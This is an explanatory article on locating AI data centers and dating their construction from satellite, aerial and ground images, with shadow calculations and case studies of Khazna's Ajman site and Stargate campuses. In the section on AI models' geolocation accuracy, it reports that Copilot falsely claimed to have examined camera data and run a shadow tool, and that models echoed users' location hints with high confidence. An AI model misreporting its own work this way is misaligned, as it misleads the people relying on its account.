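# Geolocating and dating data-center construction from satellite and ground imagery

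## What a data center shows from outside, and how it is photographed

Researchers use satellite, aerial and ground images to find out where AI data centers are, when builders put up each part of them, and how much electricity they can use. An AI data center is a building, or more often a campus of buildings, full of computers that train and run AI systems. Some of the companies behind these sites publish addresses and capacities, while others publish nothing, and an announced opening date can fall well before construction is finished. However, large campuses are hard to hide, and anyone can buy images of them.

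Part of the method, including the terms geolocation and chronolocation, comes from people who investigate wars through photographs and video. Geolocation is finding where an image was taken, or where a site known only from a description is, by matching visible features to a map or satellite image. Chronolocation uses shadows, weather, vegetation or the state of construction to establish when an image was taken. Data-center researchers also measure cooling and electrical equipment, which requires some knowledge of what the equipment is for.

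### A campus from the air

The need to remove heat determines most of the layout. A standard cabinet of AI servers, Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, holds 72 processors, is a little over two metres tall and takes up about half a square metre of floor. It draws more than 100 kilowatts, compared with the 10 or so that a cabinet commonly draws in a data center that does no AI work. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, gives these figures in *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Air alone cannot remove that much heat, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates on the chips and passes its heat to water. The water carries the heat out of the computer rooms to outdoor machines that release it into the atmosphere.

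The data halls, which hold the servers, are usually the largest buildings. They have flat or gently sloping roofs, often white or pale to reflect the sun. Distribution warehouses also fit this description, but the area around the building helps distinguish the two. A building with only trucks and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a guide by a trained imagery analyst. Epoch AI's *Methodology* looks for a combination of cooling equipment outside the building or on its roof, rows of backup generators, and a nearby substation. One feature alone is weak evidence because a substation next to a hall, for example, may serve another customer.

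The two main forms of cooling equipment are air-cooled chillers and cooling towers. An air-cooled chiller refrigerates the water from the halls and draws outside air over its coils to shed the heat. From above it is a long box with rows of small fans; at Stargate Abilene, the campus in Texas that OpenAI and Oracle use, each box has 24. A cooling tower rejects heat by evaporating water and has a few large fans. One Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The chillers that work with these towers are usually indoors, where satellites can't see them. Some sites, such as xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, use both forms. Telling them apart matters because Epoch AI estimates a site's power from the number and size of these machines, using a different formula for each type.

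Backup generators, most of which burn diesel, keep the servers running when the main supply fails. They look like thin, pale boxes without fans, spaced regularly along the walls of a hall, and some have exhaust stacks. The plans for one of the data centers that Amazon is building for Anthropic include 238 of them. On-site gas turbines provide main power, either until the grid connection is ready or alongside it. They are larger than the backup generators and have square air-inlet filters next to cylindrical exhaust stacks, which appear as circles from overhead. Many campuses have no turbines because their power comes from a plant miles away.

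The substation has transformers that lower the grid voltage for the site. In the United States, it is typically an open grey lot with steel frames, box-shaped transformers and metal conductors. A switchyard looks similar but only routes power, so it generally has no transformers. In China and the Gulf states, substation equipment may sit inside a plain rectangular building, where an analyst trained on American sites could miss it. The offices are easier to identify because they are in a small building near the entrance and the car park.

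Not all data centers have these features. Epoch AI acknowledges that the standard building of Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, has no obvious fans outside but can still house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Small data centers in ordinary commercial buildings may also have no distinctive exterior features. The Federation of American Scientists therefore limits its guide to "hyperscale" sites, which it defines as those with a capacity of at least 50 to 100 megawatts (MW).

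### Three measures of power

Megawatts are the usual measure of a data center's size, and reports often leave out which megawatts they mean. IT power is the electrical power a site can supply to its computing equipment. Facility power is IT power plus the power for cooling, conversion losses and lighting. The ratio of the two capacities is the peak PUE (power usage effectiveness):

peak PUE = facility power capacity / IT power capacity

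Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else unless it has better evidence. A campus with 500 MW of IT power would then need 600 MW of facility power if Google ran it and 700 MW if a less efficient operator did. A headline figure of "700 MW" could therefore mean 700 MW for the computers, or 700 MW for the whole facility and only 500 MW for the computers, a difference of 40 percent.

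The ordinary PUE in company reports is the energy a facility consumed over a period divided by the energy its computers consumed, so it averages over cool nights and winter. Google's average for 2025 was 1.09. Epoch's assumption is higher because the peak figure has to cover the hottest afternoon. All three terms describe capacity or a ratio, and a site with 500 MW of IT power may be drawing far less on any given day. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) equates 1,000 MW, or one gigawatt, with the electricity use of around a million American homes.

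### The images

The detail an analyst can see depends first on ground sampling distance, the width on the ground that one pixel covers. Most of the images are optical, meaning they record reflected sunlight, so clouds and smoke block the view.

Sentinel-2, a European satellite mission, provides free images that are the coarsest useful ones but also the most regular. Its sharpest bands have a resolution of 10 metres, and two satellites together pass over each point on the equator every five days, according to the European Space Agency (ESA) page *Facts and figures*. An older third satellite adds further passes until 31 December 2026, under ESA's *Sentinel-2A Extension Campaign*. At 10 metres, even one of the big Omaha fans is smaller than a pixel, but cleared land, new buildings and finished roofs show up well. Images this coarse need careful interpretation. The Federation of American Scientists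 saw a dark line in a Sentinel-2 image of a building site in the United Arab Emirates, and could identify it as the start of a paved road only from a sharper image taken a month later.

That sharper picture came from Google Earth, which offers a free but irregular archive of satellite and aerial images. Its dates can mislead. Some views combine photographs taken over several days or months. Google's *How images are collected* explains that where only a range of dates is known, the "Imagery Date" is the oldest in the range, so the image may show the ground as it was some weeks later. The time slider for historical images does the opposite, so the picture was taken on or before the displayed date. Time zones can shift either date by a day. Anyone who needs an exact date should get it from the original provider.

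To see equipment, researchers buy images from commercial satellites, mainly those of the American company Vantor and of Airbus. The Federation of American Scientists puts the threshold for most features of a campus at a resolution of 50 centimetres. For counting chiller fans, Epoch AI recommends 30 centimetres or finer, while the Federation's guide expects the fans to be distinct only in images finer than 30 centimetres. Commercial satellites record nothing finer than about 30 centimetres, so the 15-centimetre satellite images that resellers list must get their extra pixels from processing. The six newest Vantor satellites record brightness at 34 centimetres when pointed straight down but colour only at 1.36 metres, according to the Polar Geospatial Center's *Vantor Satellite Constellation*, and Vantor merges the two into one image.

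UP42's *Vantor*, a reseller's product page, gives a revisit rate of 15 times a day for such imagery. This rate counts opportunities to photograph a site. An archive holds only images that somebody has already had a satellite take, and a new image requires an order ("tasking") and a clear sky.

The cost of a satellite image depends more on the seller's minimum order than on the price per square kilometre. Stargate Abilene covers about 3.5 square kilometres. At the June 2026 rates in SkyWatch's *Vantor*, which has a minimum order of one square kilometre, a new 30-centimetre image of the site would cost about $100. LandInfo (2026), another reseller, charges only slightly more per square kilometre but has a 25-square-kilometre minimum for new Vantor images, so the same image would cost about $810. A new Airbus image would cost $3,250 from LandInfo, which has a 100-square-kilometre minimum for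 these orders, compared with about $160 at the rates in SkyWatch's *Airbus*. These minimums probably explain why published costs vary so much; the Federation's guide gives a range of hundreds to several thousand dollars an image. LandInfo's standard Vantor order also allows up to 15 percent cloud cover, which could hide the halls, and lowering the limit to 5 percent adds $20 per square kilometre.

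Aircraft fly lower than satellites and can photograph a site in finer detail. Vexcel's *U.S. Coverage Maps & 2026 Collection Plan* (2026) describes flights over most of the populated United States at resolutions of 7.5 or 15 centimetres, with up to three collections a year in urban areas. Spatial Source's *Vexcel to begin 7.5cm aerial imagery program* (2026) reports that the company plans to start covering 48 states at 7.5 centimetres in January 2027. A fan one metre across would span about three pixels at 30 centimetres and thirteen at 7.5. However, a data center can gain a whole row of chillers between two flights. The US government's aerial survey is even less frequent. USDA's *National Agriculture Imagery Program (NAIP) Imagery* lists a resolution of 30 or 60 centimetres for 2025 and a cycle of up to three years for each state.

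Analysts can choose when to use drones and ground cameras, within limits. In *Inside the reporting*, Gillies interviewed Evan Simon of the news organisation Floodlight about photographing xAI's gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi. Simon first had to earn a drone licence and check the airspace maps. From a nearby park he could not legally fly high enough to clear the trees, and he did not want to meet private security on the public road outside the plant. He eventually flew from the backyard of Krystal Polk, who lives across the street but had never had a good look at the plant because of its fences and trees. Such obstructions are typical for ground photographs. Where the view is clear, though, a ground-level camera records walls and the sides of machines, which vertical images miss.

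The table compares the options. The satellite prices come from SkyWatch, which calls them indicative. The aerial prices come from *Pricing* (2025) by SkyFi, a reseller that supplies Epoch AI with Vexcel images.

| Image | Ground sampling distance | Frequency | Price per km² | Smallest useful feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Five days or less, if the sky is clear | Free | Cleared land, a building, a finished roof |
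| Google Earth | Varies | Irregular | Free | Often generators and cooling units |
| Commercial satellite, 50 cm | 50 cm | To order | $10–14 from the archive, $20–25 new | Generators, turbine stacks, cooling-tower fans |
| Commercial satellite, 30 cm | About 30 cm | To order | $19–22.50 from the archive, $29–32.50 new | Chiller fans, at the limit |
| Aircraft (US) | 7.5–15 cm | Up to three times a year in cities | $35 at 11–15 cm, $100–115 at 7.5–10 cm, archive only | Chiller fans, clearly |
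| Drone | Depends on height and camera | Whenever a pilot can fly | No list price; licence, travel and rental | Exact type of turbine or cooler |
| Ground photograph | Depends on distance | Any day with a sightline | Little beyond travel | Walls and sides of machines |

### Who does this work

Epoch AI publishes the largest open collection, the Frontier Data Centers Hub, which opened in November 2025 with 13 American sites and is intended for researchers, policymakers, investors and the public. By December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the hub covered 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range of 30 to 79 percent. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research organisation with long experience of satellite images of nuclear sites, wants to know how far images can be used to check company announcements and, one day, international agreements on AI. The two bodies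 of work are not fully independent, because the person who wrote the Federation's guide also annotated images for Epoch's hub.

Commercial analysts sell the same kind of observation. SynMax claims in *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* that it tracks more than 2,600 data-center projects weekly by satellite and drone, and says in *Datacenter Delays are a $3 Billion Earnings Problem* that subscribers can propose targets for its drone flights. Such firms rarely publish enough for an outsider to check their findings, but the findings reach the public through the press. The Financial Times relied on SynMax for a report, summarised in Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40 percent of AI data center*, that large projects for Microsoft, OpenAI and others would miss their deadlines by more than three months. Residents have a more immediate interest, as in Memphis and Southaven,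 where people wanted to know how many gas turbines were standing, or running, near their homes.

### From a picture to a number of chips

All of these people follow some part of the same sequence of steps, though few need all of it. The first step is to locate the campus, because images of the wrong one would invalidate every later step. The analyst then uses a series of images to date the construction. This gives a date bracket, the interval between the last image without a given change and the first image that shows it. With sharper images, the analyst can count the equipment and use it, especially the cooling equipment, to estimate how much power the site could use.

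The evidence described so far shows what has been built. To judge whether a data center is switched on, analysts look for signs such as heat in thermal images, which are made from the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit. Satellites cannot see the chips inside, so Epoch AI estimates their number by dividing the estimated IT power by the power that each chip and its supporting equipment need. It usually has to infer the type of chip from what the owner has been buying. It states the result in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak performance in 8-bit arithmetic.

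Researchers disagree about how much satellite images can reveal about a data center. In late 2024 Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the images are of limited use for tracking computing power, because the number, type and power consumption of the chips are hard to determine from them. The Federation of American Scientists agrees that images cannot show the chips but defends their use for tracking construction progress and making broad estimates of capacity. The remaining dispute is over power consumption, and Epoch AI's attempt to measure it is the most ambitious claim in the field. Even a perfect count of chips would not identify who uses them, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent computing from companies such as Oracle and Amazon on terms that are often secret.

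## Locating a site and dating a photograph

Several war investigators have published guides to placing a photograph on a map. One early case was a video from August 2011 in which Libyan rebels claimed to have captured the small town of Tiji. Eliot Higgins, who later founded Bellingcat, a group that investigates conflicts from public sources, wanted to know whether they had filmed it there. The first four minutes show fighting in fairly featureless surroundings, he recalls in Bellingcat's *A Beginner's Guide to Geolocating Videos* (2014), and then a street with buildings on both sides appears. The satellite map showed only one major road in Tiji, with one mosque on it. Higgins compared the positions of the minaret, the dome and a nearby wall in the video with those on the map. They matched, as he explains in *Building expertise through UGC verification* (UGC is user-generated content), so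 he knew roughly where the camera had stood and could check the rest of the video from there.

### From a picture to a point on the map

Locating a photograph starts with listing the features in it that should also appear in a satellite image. Exposing the Invisible, a collection of guides for investigators, calls these "visual knowns". Useful ones include road junctions, pylons, ponds, tree lines and the outline of the hills. Cranes, trucks and stacks of pipe on a building site don't help because they move. A licence plate or the area code on a shop sign does not appear on a map but can still narrow down the country. Radu Casapu won the 2025 world championship of GeoGuessr, a game in which players guess where Google took a Street View image. He told Georgia Tech (2026) that he begins with roads and electricity poles, which often look the same throughout a country, then looks at vegetation,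 landscape and architecture.

The analyst then works out which way the camera was facing, often from the sunlight. Around midday in the continental United States the sun is in the south, so if shadows fall towards the camera, it was facing roughly south. For other hours, the analyst can use SunCalc, a free website that gives the sun's position and the direction and length of shadows for any place, date and time. A guide from GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, shows how to use it on a timestamped video to find the camera's direction and rule out false candidates.

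How an analyst searches for candidate places depends on how much they already know. Higgins had a town name for another Libyan video, of rebels touring the streets of Brega, but at first could see no large landmarks in it, so he sketched the pattern of the roads and looked for it on the satellite map. For cases where the analyst knows only the region, Bellingcat (2023) offers a tool that searches OpenStreetMap, a map made by volunteers, for places where several chosen features lie close together. An analyst could search for a substation, a railway and a reservoir within a kilometre of each other. The map has gaps, though, and may well be missing a campus that is still under construction.

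A good candidate site has the features shown in the photograph, in the same arrangement. If a pylon in the photograph stands directly in front of the corner of a hall, the camera was on the line that runs through both on the map. A second pair of aligned objects gives another line, and the camera stood where the two lines cross. Everything else in the photograph must appear in the correct left-to-right order for that viewpoint. EBU Spotlight's *Investigative geolocation*, a guide from the European Broadcasting Union, also recommends measuring distances on the satellite image, such as the gap between a lamppost and a traffic signal.

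Finally, the analyst looks for anything that contradicts the match. Higgins watches the whole video again to do this. *A Beginners Guide To Geolocating Videos* describes one case in which he noticed a long open area behind the cameraman, worked out from the cameraman's route where it should be, and found it on the map. Some mismatches are harmless. When Bellingcat used its search tool to find a street corner with a fountain, Street View showed the fountain dry and a different name on the corner shop, but the intersection was clearly the same. A hall missing from an old satellite image may also be harmless, because construction may not have started, but a missing hill or river would rule the candidate out.

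### A photograph with a known answer

AFP's photograph of Huawei's campus in Gui'an, in the hilly Chinese province of Guizhou, is a useful exercise because readers can check their answer against the caption. Jade Gao took it on 24 July 2026, and it appears in *China goes rural with data centres in quest to power AI* (2026), an AFP report published by The Star. The campus is Huawei's largest data center and looks like a European town, with a clock tower and a bridge of several arches.

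An analyst who has the picture without the caption would list the tower, the bridge and any visible hills as fixed features. The architecture looks European, so an analyst who relies on it will search the wrong continent. Starting with roads and poles, as Casapu does, gives some protection against this mistake, because a company that copies European façades is unlikely to copy the street lamps and power lines as well.

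An analyst who has identified the company as Huawei could still choose the wrong campus. AFP calls the complex unique in design, which may be true among data centers, but Huawei's research campus at Songshan Lake in Dongguan, more than 800 km away, also imitates European towns. To tell them apart, the analyst would count the arches, note which side of the bridge the tower stands on, and compare both with satellite images. If the tower is on the wrong side, the assumed camera position is wrong, someone has mirrored the picture, or this is the wrong campus.

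The hills in a photograph can be used to check its location independently of the buildings. PeakVisor, an app for mountaineers, can draw the skyline from any point, and its PhotoFit feature lays that outline over a photograph, as Bellingcat's *More than Mountaineering* (2023) demonstrates. The app does not recognise buildings, but the skyline can distinguish two sites in different provinces even if Huawei has built the same clock tower at both.

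The caption confirms only the campus. To work out where Gao was standing, an analyst would still have to find objects that line up in the photograph and draw lines through them.

### Buildings that look alike

Most AI campuses have no distinctive landmark. Companies use the same building design in several states and often put up a row of near-identical halls on one site, so a match between a photograph and a site is weaker evidence than it looks. Suppose a photograph shows three details, each found at one campus in ten. If the details are independent, about one campus in a thousand will have all three by chance, or two or three of the 2,600 projects that SynMax says it tracks. But if all three belong to one standard design, one campus in ten will have them all, and an analyst who treats them as independent is counting the same evidence three times.

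Data halls can be identical, so evidence from outside the building design is more useful for identifying a site. The slope of the land, the angle of the access road, the line of pylons and the shape of a drainage pond all depend on the site. So does much of the substation's layout, because it has to suit the direction from which the power lines arrive. These features can also distinguish a hall from identical neighbours, for example if it is the only one with a substation 200 metres from its north-east corner.

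Bellingcat had a similar problem with military camps in Ukraine during a 19-month search. First Draft's *Ukraine and MH17* explains that the best way to work out where a video of one camp was filmed was to compare the features of every Ukrainian base in the area of operations. But many of these camps were invisible or barely begun in the images on Google Earth and its Russian equivalent, Yandex, so Bellingcat had to ask a Ukrainian television producer to follow up with military sources. New data centers can also be missing or barely begun in free image archives.

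### Amazon in Madison County

Epoch AI used the repetition of designs to identify an Amazon data center in Mississippi. The New York Times had alerted Epoch AI's researchers to Amazon data centers in the state, and they had read that some were in Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometres. They searched satellite images of a large part of the county and found a big area of freshly cleared land, where closer views showed buildings that could be data centers. They compared these with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and concluded that they had found another.

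Higgins did much the same with mosques. In Bellingcat's *Geolocation Techniques* (2014), he collects photographs of minarets in known locations so that he can recognise them in videos. Recognising a standard Amazon building reveals only its type, not its location as a distinctive minaret would. Comparison with known buildings is still important for Amazon because its standard halls have no obvious fans.

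Epoch AI regards the comparison as confirmation. It is good evidence that the buildings are Amazon's, especially together with the news report. It doesn't rule out other Amazon sites in the county, so a capacity or opening date reported for one site could be attributed to another. A permit with the address and a site plan would settle which site the image shows if the halls, roads and substation on the plan matched the image. The county's land records could also help, but developers often buy through subsidiaries with unfamiliar names, so an unknown name on a deed proves little.

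A finished building with truck docks along its walls and no generators or substation would have counted against the match, as would a permit for Amazon's project on different land. A permit in a competitor's name would have counted against it more strongly, and that is a realistic possibility where data centers cluster. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI also found Amazon and Microsoft sites there. When images alone are not enough to locate a site, its researchers use AI tools to search for documents, which often contain a more precise address.

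### Dating a photograph by its shadows

Once analysts know where a photograph was taken, they can use its shadows to work out when. A vertical wall and its shadow on level ground form two sides of a right-angled triangle, so

tan(elevation) = height / shadow length

where elevation is the sun's angle above the horizon. Only the ratio matters, which means that the analyst can measure both lengths in pixels. The elevation in turn depends on the place, the date and the hour:

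sin(elevation) = sin(latitude) × sin(declination) + cos(latitude) × cos(declination) × cos(hour angle)

The declination is the latitude at which the sun is directly overhead at noon. It moves from 23.4° south at the December solstice to 23.4° north at the June solstice and back. The hour angle is the time before or after solar noon, when the sun is highest, converted to degrees at 15° per hour. Solar noon can be far from noon on the clock. In Gui'an, which keeps Beijing time, it falls at about 1 p.m. in late July.

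At solar noon the hour angle is zero, so north of the tropics the formula reduces to elevation = 90° − latitude + declination. Madison County and Stargate Abilene are both close to 32.5° N. The table shows the noon shadow length of a 10-metre wall at that latitude.

| Date | Declination | Sun's elevation at solar noon | Shadow of a 10 m wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter solstice | −23.4° | 34.1° | 14.8 m |
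| Equinox | 0° | 57.5° | 6.4 m |
| Summer solstice | +23.4° | 80.9° | 1.6 m |

Bellingcat's *Unsure When a Video or Photo was Taken* (2021) uses shadow length to estimate when a photograph of a man leaning on a fence in Jerusalem was taken on 14 October 2019. The man is 2.33 units tall in the image and his shadow is 3.53 units long, so the sun was about 33° above the horizon. SunCalc gave a time of 09:37, and the camera had recorded 09:43. For the method to work, the analyst needs to know the place and date, the camera should see the object and its shadow more or less side-on, the ground has to be level, and the lens must not distort the picture too much. A shadow has the same length twice a day, so the analyst also has to check whether it points west, as in the morning, or east, as in the afternoon. For a less ideal image, a still from a video filmed in Yemen, Bellingcat gives a window of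 15 minutes on either side of its estimate. Over that half hour, the shadow grows from 1.5 to 2 times the height of the man who casts it.

In these examples Bellingcat knew the date and wanted the hour. With construction photographs the date is usually what is missing, and the length of a shadow is not enough to find it unless the hour is known. At 32.5° N a 10-metre wall casts a 10-metre shadow at noon in mid-February, but also in the middle of a June afternoon. A legible clock in the picture would solve the problem, and Gui'an's tower might even provide one. Otherwise, the direction of the shadow supplies the missing information:

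sin(declination) = sin(latitude) × sin(elevation) + cos(latitude) × cos(elevation) × cos(azimuth)

The azimuth is the sun's compass bearing, measured clockwise from north. To find it, the analyst takes the bearing of a wall from a satellite image and measures the shadow's angle against the wall. Cylab's *Shadow analysis #1*, a tutorial from a Belgian laboratory, steps through dates in SunCalc until both the sun's elevation and azimuth fit, and dates its example to 18 March 2025 at 13:13.

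Even then, shadows usually fit two dates in a year, because the sun passes through each declination once on its way north and once on its way south. The two dates merge only at the solstices. For example, if a 10-metre wall at 32.5° N casts a 10-metre shadow due north, the sun's declination is −12.5°, which it reaches around 16 February and again around 26 October. Cylab's shadows would recur in late September, and the 24 July shadows in AFP's Gui'an picture would also fit a date around 20 May.

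The state of construction can show which of the two dates is right. If the photograph with the 10-metre shadow shows a bare steel frame, and satellite images show empty ground there in June 2025 and a finished roof in December 2025, the photograph must date from late October. Ben Strick, who worked on the BBC's investigation of executions in Cameroon, describes a similar method in a guide for GIJN. A building that was absent from satellite images in 2014 but present in 2016 gave a broad date range, which the angle of the sun narrowed.

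The precision of the date depends on the season. Near an equinox, the sun's noon elevation changes by 0.4° a day, and the noon shadow of a 10-metre wall at 32.5° N changes by about 10 centimetres. An analyst who can measure the sun's elevation to within 1° can therefore date the picture to within two or three days. Near a solstice, the noon elevation takes 17 days to change by 1°, so the same measurement leaves a window of almost five weeks. Sloping ground adds error, so a finished road or concrete slab is a better surface to measure than fresh earthworks.

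This is most useful for ground and drone photographs posted without a date. Commercial satellite images have a recorded time, so for them the calculation is more useful in reverse, to get a building's height from its shadow. Software can also use shadows to check a claimed time and place. *GeoContext* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) cites a 2018 method by Li and colleagues that infers the sun's position from a single shadow and caught 91.5 percent of falsified photographs.

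### How accurate people and AI models are

Published tests of geolocation mostly use street scenes, holiday pictures and news photographs, so they only indirectly indicate how well anyone would locate data centers. Untrained people do badly on these tests. In *GeoAgent* (Mukherjee, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026), six volunteers with beginner or intermediate experience of GeoGuessr played 380 rounds in Street View. Their median error was 996 km, and they named the right city 7 percent of the time. Gemini 3.0 Flash, the AI model with the lowest median error, was off by a median of 5 km over 1,200 locations and named the right city for half of them.

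Experts are far better than the volunteers. *GeoGuesser Bench* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on 42 rounds from the finals of the GeoGuessr world championships. The better of the two finalists' guesses in each round earned an average score equivalent to an error of 70 km, against 207 km for the best model, Claude Opus 4.8. The players had only one minute a round, while the models could take up to 40 steps, but the players also had a map, and taking the better of two guesses raises their score. In *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026), three top players named the right country 90 to 97 percent of the time and the best model 91 percent.

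These distances are too large to identify a building. Half of Gemini's guesses were off by more than 5 km, and an error of 5 km leaves a circle of almost 80 square kilometres to search, more than twenty times the area of Stargate Abilene. When Mao and colleagues also asked for place names, the five strongest models on that task got the country right in 81 to 89 percent of cases but the street in only 27 to 45 percent. The street figures are rough because there were just 11 street questions. Plain surroundings, such as an industrial estate, make the task harder. *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that models did well on pictures like those on social media and struggled with less distinctive scenes.

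Some of the models' mistakes are the kind that searching for contradictions is meant to catch. GIJN's *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation* republishes a 2025 test in which Bellingcat used 20 of its own holiday photographs. One showed a beach hotel at Noordwijk in the Netherlands, with a Ferris wheel behind the dunes. Many models misidentified it as Scheveningen, another Dutch resort with a Ferris wheel, although the wheel there stands on a pier. Only Google's AI Mode identified Noordwijk. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Why AI Models Are Bad at Verifying Photos* (2025), Grok misidentified a photograph of floods in Valencia as Venice because someone in it was wearing a "Venice Beach" shirt. Companies have since replaced many of the models in both tests.

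A photograph's date seems harder to establish than its location. The Columbia researchers gave seven chatbots ten press photographs, and the chatbots identified the location more often than the date. Only 14 of 280 answers had the right place, date and photographer. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Information Verification* (2025) reports that outside evidence could establish the place for 70 percent of the 50 sample items for a verification contest, and the time for 30 percent. The items were mostly about war and violence.

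An analyst who already suspects a particular site also risks having a model wrongly confirm it. Zhang and Wang showed five models, including Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, a photograph and asked whether it had been taken within 150 metres of a named place. None could reliably tell the right place from others a few hundred metres away, and the models stated a confidence of at least 0.8 for 84 percent of the false claims they accepted. In another experiment, the models had to name the location after a hint such as "I took this near X". At sites that were hard to recognise, the typical error was as large as the distance between the site and X, so the models were in effect repeating the hint. Asking a model where a campus might be is therefore safer than asking whether it is Amazon's site in Madison County.

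A model's explanations also need checking. Talreja and colleagues scored explanations by how well they agreed with those of expert players. Other experts averaged 57 out of 100 and the best model 44, and the models' explanations often cited details that were not in the picture. When the Columbia researchers asked Copilot about a photograph of an earthquake in Myanmar, its answer placed the picture at Saint Basil's Cathedral in Moscow and included claims that it had examined the camera data and run Bellingcat's shadow tool. Foeke Postma, who ran Bellingcat's tests, still finds the models useful for interpreting details he might not immediately notice.

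## Dating construction from a series of satellite images

A series of satellite images can only date a change to the period between the last image without it and the first image with it. One example is Stargate Shackelford, a campus near Abilene, Texas, that Vantage Data Centers is building for Oracle and OpenAI. According to the timeline in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, builders had just started the steel frame of Building 1 on 18 January 2026 and were working on the frames of Buildings 1 to 3 on 14 April. Steelwork on Building 2 therefore began in the 86 days between. An analyst who needs a single date should use the midpoint, 2 March, because it is off by at most 43 days.

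Published dates often differ from the midpoint of the bracket. For its build-time statistics, Epoch AI dates a milestone to the earliest evidence that a site has passed it. When that evidence is an image, the date is the end of the bracket, so it can be late by up to the bracket's full width. Epoch AI acknowledges that a campus may already have 1.2 or 1.5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity when new evidence first shows it above 1 GW. Durations are less certain than dates, because the uncertainty in a duration is the sum of the widths of two brackets. If an analyst can narrow the start of clearing to a 20-day bracket and the start of steelwork to an 86-day bracket, the time between them could fall anywhere in a 106-day range.

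The earlier image also has to be good enough to show the change. A bare steel frame is barely visible in a 10-metre Sentinel-2 image, so a foundation that looks empty in one is poor evidence that the steelwork hadn't started.

### Clouds, old pictures and radar

Epoch AI finds that low-resolution images are available about every three days and high-resolution ones only sporadically, and that weather can spoil either. Cloud widens brackets by more than the average gap between clear images suggests. Suppose a satellite passes every five days and a random half of its images are clear. The clear images are then ten days apart on average, but a change is more likely to fall in a long gap than in a short one, so the average bracket is 15 days. Real cloud comes in spells, which makes the long gaps longer.

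Radar satellites could fill some of these gaps because they send out microwaves and record the echoes, which works at night and through cloud. For data centers, though, the Federation of American Scientists lists radar only as a subject for future research, and Epoch AI's published methodology relies on optical images, drones and documents.

If an image is misdated, the event may fall outside the bracket. Google Earth's ordinary view gives the earliest possible date for its imagery, so relying on that date may end the bracket too early. The historical view gives the latest possible date, which may start the bracket too late. If a view combines several photographs, the analyst needs the date of the photograph that shows the building.

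People also reuse old pictures. In July 2024 the Memphis utility published an annotated image of the substations for xAI's Colossus, using a Google Earth picture from April 2023. Anyone who dated the image by its publication would have been off by almost 15 months.

### What each stage looks like

The Federation divides construction into eight stages. The table adds the coarsest kind of image likely to date each stage, based mainly on what the Federation and Epoch AI have managed to see.

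| Stage | What appears from above | Image needed |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare earth, tracks, a perimeter | Sentinel-2 |
| Planning of the halls | Outlines of buildings on the ground | Sentinel-2 for the largest outlines, otherwise 50 cm |
| Foundations | Slabs, membranes, exposed ground between them | 50 cm |
| Steel frame | Thin lines and their shadows | 50 cm or finer |
| Roof | A large surface, usually pale | Sentinel-2 |
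| Cladding | Very little, because walls are vertical | An oblique aerial or ground photograph |
| Cooling and substation | Rows of machines, transformers | 50 cm for most equipment, 30 cm for chiller fans |
| Commissioning | Nothing reliable | Other evidence, such as thermal images |

An analyst can therefore save money by buying high-resolution images only for the stages that Sentinel-2 misses. A high-resolution image of the foundations is worth buying even if their date doesn't matter much. The Federation suggests that the foundations may show how the rows of server racks will run. They can't be photographed from above once the roof is on.

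The stages overlap, and builders can skip some. At Shackelford, Building 1 was getting its roof while its neighbours were still bare frames. In 2025, Meta installed chips in climate-controlled fabric tents instead of permanent buildings. SynMax's *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026) dates the land clearing for one of these tent projects to 27 April and the first structures to 22 June, and ranks it as the fastest of the 138 projects in its 2025 data. An analyst who waited for a steel frame and a permanent roof at that site would have missed the start of computing.

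### Khazna's data center in Ajman

The Federation used this method to check announcements by the developer Khazna. On 15 October 2024, Khazna announced a 100 MW data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates, with 20 halls of 5 MW each and an area of 100,000 square metres. The Federation followed its construction with freely available images.

| Date of image | Source | What the Federation saw |
|---|---|---|
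| 3 May 2024 | Google Earth | Two fenced construction yards and some white storage units |
| 14 October 2024 | Sentinel-2 | The outline of the perimeter, with a dark line inside it |
| 16 November 2024 | Google Earth | The dark line was the start of a paved road |
| 3 April 2025 | Google Earth | Unfinished foundations, with bare ground to the east |
| 28 May and 10 June 2025 | Google Earth | Pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark foundation layer |
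| 22 August 2025 | Google Earth | A metal framework near completion, with bare foundation at the eastern end |
| 13 November 2025 | Sentinel-2 | A roof well advanced |

In its October announcement, reproduced in Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW*, Khazna claimed that the project had already broken ground. The Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows disturbed earth, and the Federation judges the claim accurate. The images in the study show only that work began between 3 May and 14 October. Other Sentinel-2 images could probably narrow that range to a week or two in such a dry climate.

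The schedule in the same announcement was unrealistic. Khazna expected to finish in 15 months and to be operational by the third quarter of 2025. Fifteen months from the announcement is January 2026, so the two targets agree only if Khazna started counting between April and June 2024. The Federation calls the plan aggressive because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning. The August image, taken with less than six weeks of the quarter left, shows a building without a complete frame, so Khazna can't have met the third-quarter target.

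The Federation's most serious charge is that Khazna falsely claimed to have finished the steel. On 21 April 2025 Khazna said that the first phase was due for completion in December 2026, "with the steel structures now complete", as reported by TradeArabia. The Federation's evidence is the 3 April image, which shows unfinished foundations. That image was taken 18 days before the announcement, so by itself it shows only that the steel was unfinished on 3 April. The Federation's conclusion also depends on the judgement that no contractor could lay the remaining foundations and put up the eastern part of the frame in 18 days. That is very probably right, but it rests on knowledge of how fast people build.

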